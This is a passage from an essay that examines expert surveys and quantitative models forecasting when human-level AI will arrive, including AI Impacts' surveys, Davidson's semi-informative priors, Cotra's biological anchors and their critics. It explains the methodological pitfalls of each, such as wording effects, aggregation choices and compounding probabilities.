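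AI Impacts had asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016. Respondents estimated how far their area had come since they started in it, as a fraction of the distance from that starting point to software that matches people at the tasks the area studies. An answer of 13% from someone who had worked in an area for six years implies about forty more years at the same pace. The median of 107 usable answers was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey.

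Hanson suggested that the difference arose because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. This explains part of it. The 69 respondents with less than ten years in their subfield had an implied median of 24 years, the 38 with ten or more had 86, and the eight with twenty or more had 142, though eight people are too few to say much about veterans in general. The two surveys also covered different subfields. For instance, nobody in the 2016 sample worked on analogical reasoning or knowledge representation.

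Veterans' answers imply longer waits, perhaps because progress has recently sped up and their averages include many slow years that newcomers never saw. Another possible explanation is that newcomers overrate the advances they have witnessed. In 2016, 67% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, and 10% said it had moved faster in the first half. This favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

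*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that seniority made no clear difference when respondents to the same survey were asked directly for a date. So the veterans don't seem to have been more pessimistic than their juniors. More likely, they didn't extrapolate in a straight line, and the division produced a date they wouldn't have given.

### Where the division goes wrong

Dividing distance by speed assumes that the same amount of work is done every year. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, the remaining 95% requires nineteen times as much work, which would take 380 years by this method. But if progress is proportional to person-years, and the workforce has doubled every five years and continues to do so, it would take about 21 years. With a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.5, meaning that the rate of progress grows with the square root of the workforce,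 it would take about 39 years.

Hanson could answer that five of the nine people who commented on the pace saw no acceleration even though the field's resources were growing, so each step must have taken more resources than the last. But then steady progress requires resources to keep growing. If researchers' computing power grew a thousandfold in those twenty years, another 372 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10^56, which is physically impossible. The figure of 372 years is therefore hard to defend, because human-level AI should arrive much sooner if progress speeds up as resources grow, and progress should slow down long before 2392 if it only holds steady while they grow.

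The second half of this argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks the field lacks ideas rather than computers, but they would still have to explain why new ideas should keep coming at a constant rate for four centuries.

Another problem pushes the estimates the other way. Solving one part of a problem often reveals how much else there is to solve, as *The AI Progress Paradox* argues using the example of self-driving cars. A researcher who said 10% in 2012 might say 10% again after a decade of real progress, because they now include more in "human level". Early answers would then have been too optimistic.

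The step from subfields to AI as a whole is doubtful too. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It could arrive later if it needs the slowest subfields, or some that don't exist yet. It could also arrive sooner if one method advances many subfields together, as language models later did for text-based subfields. Hanson thinks progress is unlikely to be so "lumpy" that human-level AI arrives without much warning, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

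The organisers asked for the fraction again in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median projection from their answers was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly for a date. The rough agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, though respondents may have had a date in mind and chosen a fraction to fit.

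### Surveys that ask for a date

In 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years since the summer workshop. The organisers asked the audience to vote on the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never. The question echoes the original Dartmouth proposal and is very demanding, since someone can expect machines to do every job and still doubt that they will simulate every aspect of a mind. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these results along with those of a new survey.

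Two small polls at specialist conferences gave earlier dates. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on AGI to name the year by which AI had a 50% chance of reaching each of three milestones. The medians were 2030 for passing a third-grade exam, which nine-year-olds take, 2040 for passing the Turing test, and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. These respondents evidently thought, as Good had, that most of the work is in reaching the level of a child. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at another conference about human-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 2050.

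Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as AI that could match a typical person in most professions, which is much easier than beating people at every task, as later surveys required. They wrote to people who had attended conferences on AGI or a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of these 549 people, 170 answered, and their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040.

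This median depends heavily on who answered. Attendees of the AGI conference gave 72 of the 170 answers, and their median was 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. Only 29 of the hundred most-cited authors replied, and only about a tenth of the Greek association's members did.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of neural networks with 40% and large datasets with 36%. A third chose methods that were still unknown. For these respondents, as for McCarthy, predicting a date partly meant guessing when someone would have the missing idea.

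Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run the longest series, with nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They tried to contact every author who had recently published at major machine-learning venues, two at first and six from 2023. They used the demanding definition of HLMI and asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019. Its threshold for human-level AI was that machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey reworded many of the 2016 questions, so the results are not strictly comparable.

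The table below lists the primary dates. The last row comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

| Fielded | Answers used | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
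| 2019 | 296 | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | As in 2016 | 2042 |
| April–May 2026 | Panel | – | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |

Grace's team collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but published them only in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that the team invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies, and removed people it had invited by mistake. (Portfolio gives 2059 and not 2060 for the 2022 survey.)

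The median forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. The median wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

It is less clear what respondents had changed their minds about. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or replicating a machine-learning paper. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year if it chose to, which is about as close as these surveys come to asking how much work remains. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within about ten years, so their dates couldn't have moved thirteen years earlier.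 Still, respondents seem to have revised their overall impression of the field much more than their forecasts for individual tasks.

Some organisers have also asked what happens after HLMI. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. The median thirty-year estimate was 90% among the AGI conference-goers and 50% among the most-cited authors. In 2023, with the harder definition of HLMI, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

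### From individual answers to one date

Most of the later medians come from a curve that combines all the responses, not from the date the middle respondent gave. Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance within ten years, 50% within thirty and 90% within eighty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes the two steps that turn thousands of these triples into one curve, both of which involve judgement.

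In the first step, analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. Grace's team uses the gamma distribution, in which the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = [1 / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*)] ∫₀^*t* *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*/θ) d*x*.

Here *k* sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer finds the *k* and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

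The second step combines the curves. Grace and colleagues average all respondents' probabilities for each year, and their headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Zhang and colleagues instead draw a single curve from the median *k* and the median θ.

Suppose three researchers each see a constant yearly chance of HLMI, and their 50% dates are 10, 40 and 160 years away. Averaging their probability curves gives a 50% date about 35 years away, using the median parameters gives 40 years, and averaging the three dates gives 70. One distant answer can make the average of the dates much later. For this reason, the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where respondents could choose any year up to 5000, was 2040 but the mean was 2081.

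The choice between the two curve methods has made little difference to the central date with real data. The 2016 answers give 2061 by the first method and 2058 by the second. The choice matters more for the 10% and 90% dates, because the second method produces a steeper curve.

The gamma distribution also assumes that HLMI arrives eventually, because its probability always rises towards 100%. But in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4% of respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. The medians leave these answers out, which makes the dates somewhat too early.

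### How the wording changes the answer

The largest known influence on the estimated date is whether researchers are asked about tasks or occupations. In 2023, they gave a date of 2047 when asked about every task and 2116 when asked about every occupation, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024, when the date for every occupation was 2098.

Both versions of the question asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, but that could explain the later date only if respondents ignored the instruction, as some may have.

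Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. And before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for a truck driver, a surgeon, a shop assistant and an AI researcher, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than people asked about tasks in the abstract.

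The answers about AI researchers are especially hard to reconcile with those about HLMI. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, but their median for automating the work of an AI researcher was 109 years. North Americans said 74 years and about 124. If either group were right on both counts, machines would do every task better than people for fifty years or more before they could replace an AI researcher. Professional pride may explain some of the gap.

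The organisers also varied how they asked for probabilities. Half the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the chance of HLMI within each. A consistent forecaster's answers would imply the same probabilities either way. In 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar difference in 2019.

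Neither format is known to be more accurate, so it is reasonable for the organisers to combine them, but the headline date of 2047 then depends partly on their decision to give each format to half the sample. They could have combined the answers about tasks and occupations in the same way, but they report a separate date for each. Press reports nearly always quote the earlier of these two dates.

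### The organisers' replies to critics

The response rates look low, and people with strong views might be more willing to reply. Grace responds to this concern in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but about 10% is expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. The 2023 survey invited nearly that many and had a response rate of 15%, compared with 4% for another recent survey of AI researchers. Her team offered $50, sent many reminders, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because they objected to its content.

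Much of the *FAQ* defends the survey's results about human extinction, which have attracted the most criticism. The known biases seem to make the median dates slightly too late. People who studied in Asia expect HLMI sooner, and in 2023 they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities.

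Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which Grace's team draws its sample. It is hard to say how much this matters. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the frontier companies. If academics also expect human-level AI later, a survey with more company staff would have an earlier median. That median wouldn't necessarily be more accurate, because company staff, like AGI researchers, may be self-selected optimists.

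A more serious objection, which Grace and colleagues concede, is that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in predicting it. The 2016 team acknowledged that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They still saw grounds for hope, because long-term progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and because the average of many forecasts is usually better than a randomly chosen one.

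However, averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Wording effects push respondents' answers in the same direction, so surveying more people doesn't reduce them. The confidence interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because individual forecasts had converged. Grace and colleagues only knew more precisely how the average researcher would answer that particular question.

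The regional differences are also troubling. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia and those with first degrees from North America gave dates 44 years apart for a 50% chance of human-level AI, although both groups published at the same conferences. Similar gaps appeared in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Differences in technical knowledge can't explain much of the 2016 gap, and nobody has shown what does.

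Individual answers may also not be stable over time. Zhang and colleagues matched the answers of 49 people to those they had given in 2016. The group's combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, while the date for the field as a whole barely changed. With so few people this could be chance, but it is the only direct check on whether researchers give the same answer when asked again.

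Grace accepts much of this. She writes that respondents disagree so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, though their combined judgement might still be good, and that readers should treat the results as rough estimates. Her main defence is that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and that many relatively well-informed guesses are better than one nobody has acknowledged making. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but it doesn't justify preferring 2042 to, say, 2035 or 2060.

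### The 2026 panel and a poll about breakthroughs

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel addresses some of these objections. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public. The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see who changes their mind. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

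The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. People with proven forecasting skill gave nearly the same date as people without it, but the superforecasters proved their skill on questions that resolve within a few years.

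Without the condition, the median date would be later than 2050. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%). The survey medians from Grace's team do not have this condition, although their curves in effect assume that HLMI will come.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises a question that made respondents choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. People tend to favour a middle option, so the choice of scenarios can influence the result. The criticism is fair, but the 2050 date comes from a different question.

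In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI by about 2030, two decades before the panel's median. But the poll's definition is looser than the panel's, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the respondents are typical.

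Unusually, Cybernews also asked what kind of work remains. Only 19.4% said current methods were enough for AGI, another 26.2% said they might be, and 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. For superintelligence the share who wanted a breakthrough rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

About 66% of respondents thought AGI was already here or at most five years away, so at least 18% must have both held that view and believed AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Unless they thought the breakthrough had already happened, they were predicting when someone would have a new idea, which McCarthy thought could take between five and 500 years.

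## Models that derive a date from research effort

Unlike a poll answer, a model of AI timelines has to include the reasoning behind its date, so readers can change an input and see how far the date moves. These models differ mainly in whether they count years of trying, person-years, computing power, or steps that still have to succeed.

### Counting years of failure

In Davidson's central estimate, 65 years of failure to build AGI lower the yearly chance of success from one in 300 to one in 365. He calls his method semi-informative priors. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson bases his on little more than how much effort people have put into AI research, the fact that AGI hasn't arrived, and how long other ambitious projects took.

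He began with Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that has failed to happen in *n* attempts has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. If each year since 1956 counts as an attempt, the 64 failures up to 2020 give AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But someone who applied the rule at the Dartmouth workshop would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the arbitrary length of an attempt, and counting months instead of years would raise the ten-year figure to 99%.

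Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose how hard the problem looked at the start. If *p* is the probability that the first trial succeeds, the chance for the next trial after *n* failures is

1 / (1/*p* + *n*/*v*).

Here *v* is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster believes in *p*. The larger it is, the less each failure matters. Laplace's rule is the special case with *p* = 1/2 and *v* = 1. The central setting, *p* = 1/300 and *v* = 1, gives

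1 / (300 + 65) = 1/365.

With *v* = 0.5, the same failures would lower the chance to 1/430, and with *v* = 10, only to about 1/307. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and the choice within that range makes little difference when *p* is this small.

The formula moves the even-odds date further away with each year that passes without success, even though the chance for any single year barely changes. On the central setting, a forecaster in 1956 would have put that date 299 years away. After 65 years without success, it is another 364 years away.

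Nearly everything depends on *p*, which nobody can measure. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present problems that resemble AGI in some respect:

| Reference class | Suggested value of *p* | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 conservatively, 1/50 optimistically | Most |
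| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he listed eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so his conservative estimate assumes only a 25% chance of success in a hundred years, which gives 1/300. He used the second class to rule out absurdly high estimates, because if ten such technologies each had a high yearly chance, the model would predict several world-changing inventions per decade. The conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

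Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for *p*, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. A *p* of 1/300 gives a 4.2% chance.

### Counting research instead of years

A calendar year is a poor measure of research effort because it counts the same whether ten or ten thousand researchers are working. In a second version of the model, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far.

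The reason for using percentages comes from a standard growth equation by the economist Charles Jones,

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L* *A*^φ,

in which *A* is the level of the technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes new progress easier (above 0) or harder (below 0). As long as φ is below 1, each 1% increase in total research eventually raises *A* by a fixed percentage. Davidson then assumes that each 1% increase in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He concedes that this is not a trivial assumption. It suits a forecaster who doesn't know whether the job takes thousands of person-years or millions.

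He still needed to convert the yearly *p* into a chance per trial. He supposed that his yearly figures would be right for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average growth of the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades, so he used about 11% for AI. At that rate AI gets through roughly 2.5 typical years of research in every calendar year. The 64 years to 2020 count as 159 typical years, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 40. With *p* = 1/300 and *v* = 1, the chance of success by 2036 becomes

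40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%,

about twice the calendar-year result. Faster growth means that the field has failed more often than the calendar suggests, but it also means that many more trials are coming. If researcher-years grew by only 3% a year, the figure would be 3.2%, and at 21% it would be 11%.

This version can also estimate the chance that a hundred graduate-years of work would produce AGI. If the field has done 10,000 person-years so far, a hundred more is exactly one trial, and on the same settings the chance is about one in 1,900. Someone who claims that a hundred graduate-years would be enough is therefore claiming to know something specific about the right approach, which the model deliberately leaves out.

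A third version counts increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system and gives 15%. Davidson combined all three, with an initial 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other settings he considers plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, says in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) that the framework depends very heavily on *p*, and therefore on a subjective choice of reference classes. Davidson admits this. He also lists a more serious weakness, that the model ignores how capable existing systems are. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today the omission probably makes them too low, because the model takes into account that AGI has not arrived but not what language models can do.

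### Diminishing returns to research

A model that turns a stated distance into person-years requires an estimate of how quickly software improves with research effort, which the researcher-year model includes in its choice of *p*. The usual measure is *r*, the returns to research effort. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power for a given result. If efficiency grows as cumulative research to the power *r*, then doubling cumulative research doubles efficiency *r* times. In Jones's equation, *r* = 1/(1 − φ).

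As an illustration, suppose researchers have spent 10,000 person-years so far and human-level AI needs ten more doublings of efficiency, an improvement of about a thousandfold:

| *r* | Total research must grow by a factor of | Further person-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | About 34 million | About 340 billion |
| 1 | 1,024 | About 10 million |
| 1.2 | About 320 | About 3.2 million |
| 2 | 32 | About 310,000 |
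| 3.6 | About 7 | About 59,000 |

Both inputs are invented, but the values of *r* come from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. At the bottom of the range, everyone alive would need about forty years to complete ten doublings. At the top, a few thousand researchers could complete them within about twenty years, ignoring any parallelisation penalty.

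When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the first growth rate divided by the second. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and growth in research staff at 0.86, both in natural logarithms, so efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4. These rates give an *r* of about 1.07.

The figure of 0.92 combines four estimates. The paper's preferred estimate, 1.17, is based on the fall in the computing power needed to *run* a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Because it comes from a few open models over a short period, the paper pools it with three estimates based on training. Using 1.17 alone would raise *r* to about 1.36 and cut the effort in the illustration from 6.5 million person-years to 1.6 million.

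The other growth rate is just as doubtful. The 0.86 comes from staff numbers at leading AI companies. Davidson's figure of 11% growth for the whole field, which covers an earlier period, is about 0.10 in the same units and would make *r* almost nine. Which figure is right depends on what share of the improvement came from those companies.

The rapid growth of computing power, which complicated Chan and colleagues' estimate of λ, could also make estimates of *r* too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) addresses this by counting computing power used for experiments as part of research effort and weighting each input by its share of spending.

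Suppose efficiency triples every year while staff grow at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year. Counting only staff gives *r* = 1.28. If half of the spending goes on computing power, and computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, *r* drops to about 1.03.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models whose uncertainty ranges extend above and below 1. The value 1 is especially important in arguments about AI systems that do research themselves. Better data would help, but Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes frequent measurements of software progress as uncommon. Computer chess is one of the fields it could study.

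Even an exact value of *r* would not give a date. Someone would still have to say how many doublings remain.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to measure the remaining distance in computing power instead of labour in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and when somebody could afford it.

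AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the approach of comparing computers with brains to Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010 from the number of operations a brain performs each second, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Cotra later estimated the computation needed to train a brain, which is usually far more than the amount needed to run one, as Moravec had estimated.

Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra compared this with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in thirty years, a few times more than GPT-3's training took. The largest anchor is all the computation done by animals'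 nervous systems over the whole of evolution. Her high-end estimate for this was about 10^52 FLOP.

She also considered a case between these extremes, training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. *Biological Anchors*, an explanation of her report by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the compute required as *H* × 10^30 FLOP, where *H* is the horizon, roughly the number of seconds before the system gets feedback on whether an action was good. Feedback takes a second when playing a slot machine but can take ten years when founding a company. A one-second horizon requires 10^30 FLOP, and a one-year horizon about 3 × 10^37.

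Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average and estimated how fast the available computation was growing. She used effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently researchers' algorithms use it. If effective compute has to grow by a factor of *D* and multiplies by *g* every year, the wait is

*T* = log *D* / log *g* years.

For example, at 3.6-fold growth a year, covering twelve more powers of ten takes about 22 years. Her full model combined many distances and gave a median of about 2050, though later summaries put it at 2050, 2052 or 2053. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI and partly because she had become more confident that larger neural networks would achieve it.

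In a 2023 review, Epoch AI compared Cotra's original model with four others and asked its staff how far they trusted each:

| Model | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | After 2100 | 28% |
| Historical changes in economic growth | 3% | 8% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Counting insights | 4% | 8% | After 3000 | 3% |
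| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 2064 | 3% |

The model that counts insights comes closest to estimating how much research remains. It assumes that researchers make major discoveries at a steady rate, fitted to the record since 1945, and it relies on a guess about what share of the necessary discoveries they have already made. Its median date is far off because most of those discoveries may still be missing. But the model ignores growth in the number of researchers, and this omission is hard to justify unless each discovery is becoming correspondingly harder to make.

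The models gave widely different dates, and staff also disagreed widely about how to weight them. One person gave Davidson's model 50% and Cotra's 42%, while another gave Davidson's 8% and Cotra's 83%. The weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, a date that no single model gives.

### The parameter that was wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with measurements from 2020 to 2025. Her forecasts for spending and the price of computing power were fairly close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On these figures, algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap. At the faster rate, the twelve powers of ten in the earlier example take under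 12 years instead of 22.

Cotra used computing power instead of person-years because it is easier to measure. Research labour enters her model mainly through algorithmic progress, which depends on what researchers discover, and her largest error was in estimating that progress.

She had acknowledged that she knew little about this parameter and had spent less time on it than on the other three main ones. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because the classifiers had a narrow, well-defined benchmark that many researchers were directly trying to beat.

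Her adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks, and is faster on hard ones, where researchers haven't already made the easy improvements. Even without the adjustment, her estimate would have been much too low. Using 70% instead of 30% would only shorten the 22 years in the example to about 18.

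A model with more uncertainty about this parameter would have given early dates a higher probability. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the report for using single values instead of distributions for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. Alexander agrees, and notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast.

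*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* updates Davidson's model, a successor to Cotra's that includes AI systems helping with research. It adds newer measurements and estimates of how much research work current systems could automate. In the central scenario, the economy is now fully automated in 2027 or 2028, and the mean date is 2030. The paper reports that effective compute is growing about 12-fold a year, while the original model had assumed about 2.5-fold. This is a larger error than the one Alexander reports.

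This is strong evidence that Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but much weaker evidence that a date around 2030 is right, because the corrected models still use her method of estimating how much computation is enough. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible mainly because informed people now expect earlier dates, but they could be wrong too.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky had rejected Cotra's method altogether. He argued that nobody had shown that the amount of computation in brains or in evolution is much of a guide to how much an AI needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as a calculation about aircraft in 1900 could not have allowed for what engineers knew by 1920. He thought the date would be earlier than Cotra's median, because if the current approach wasn't going to work until the 2050s, people would probably find a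 better one first.

Alexander gives him credit for the conclusion but not for the mechanism. Alexander thinks that progress by early 2026 had come mostly from more computing power and gradual improvements, as Cotra assumed, and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. He also argues that the strange anchors did little harm, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

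*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* rejects this defence. Over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematodes, and it is hard to see what these tiny worms have to do with how much computation it takes to train an AI. The essay argues that if a method produces an anchor like that, we should also distrust its anchors that look sensible.

The essay contrasts this with a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The error can be larger even for ordinary quantities, and the essay's own estimate of the number of American car dealerships was wrong by a factor of about ten. But if one guess has no connection to the answer, accuracy in the others doesn't help.

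The essay also argues that there was an important change of method. From 2024, companies got large gains by letting models use more computation for each answer, and Cotra's model did not measure this computation. The essay cites GPT-5, whose increase in training computation over its predecessor was probably much smaller than the increases for earlier GPT generations. Alexander considers this change of method too small to count as the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky meant. Alexander and the essay mostly disagree about what to call the change, since both accept that progress was faster than Cotra's growth rates implied.

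Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the anchors themselves, which remain untested until someone builds a transformative AI. It is weaker against the rest of the model, because Cotra made her assumptions explicit and others were able to find and replace the faulty growth rate. Critics would have had little idea which assumption to check if the forecast had been only "earlier than 2050".

### Multiplying the steps

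Another kind of model lists everything that has to happen and multiplies the probabilities. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this approach for AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at a person's cost or less. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
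| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the effort | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
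| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, even though most of the individual probabilities look moderate. This contrast is the method's main attraction, because it makes people notice how many things could go wrong, which is easy to overlook when guessing a date directly.

The same feature makes it easy to get a number that is far too low, because modest underestimates at each step compound. The typical step in this list has a probability of about 58%. If every step were really 75% likely, the product would be 5.6%, fourteen times as high. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

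Correlation between steps can have an even larger effect. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 25% chance. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 60% chance. Multiplying the ten averages gives 0.6%, but the real chance that all ten steps succeed is about 30%, because they tend to succeed together.

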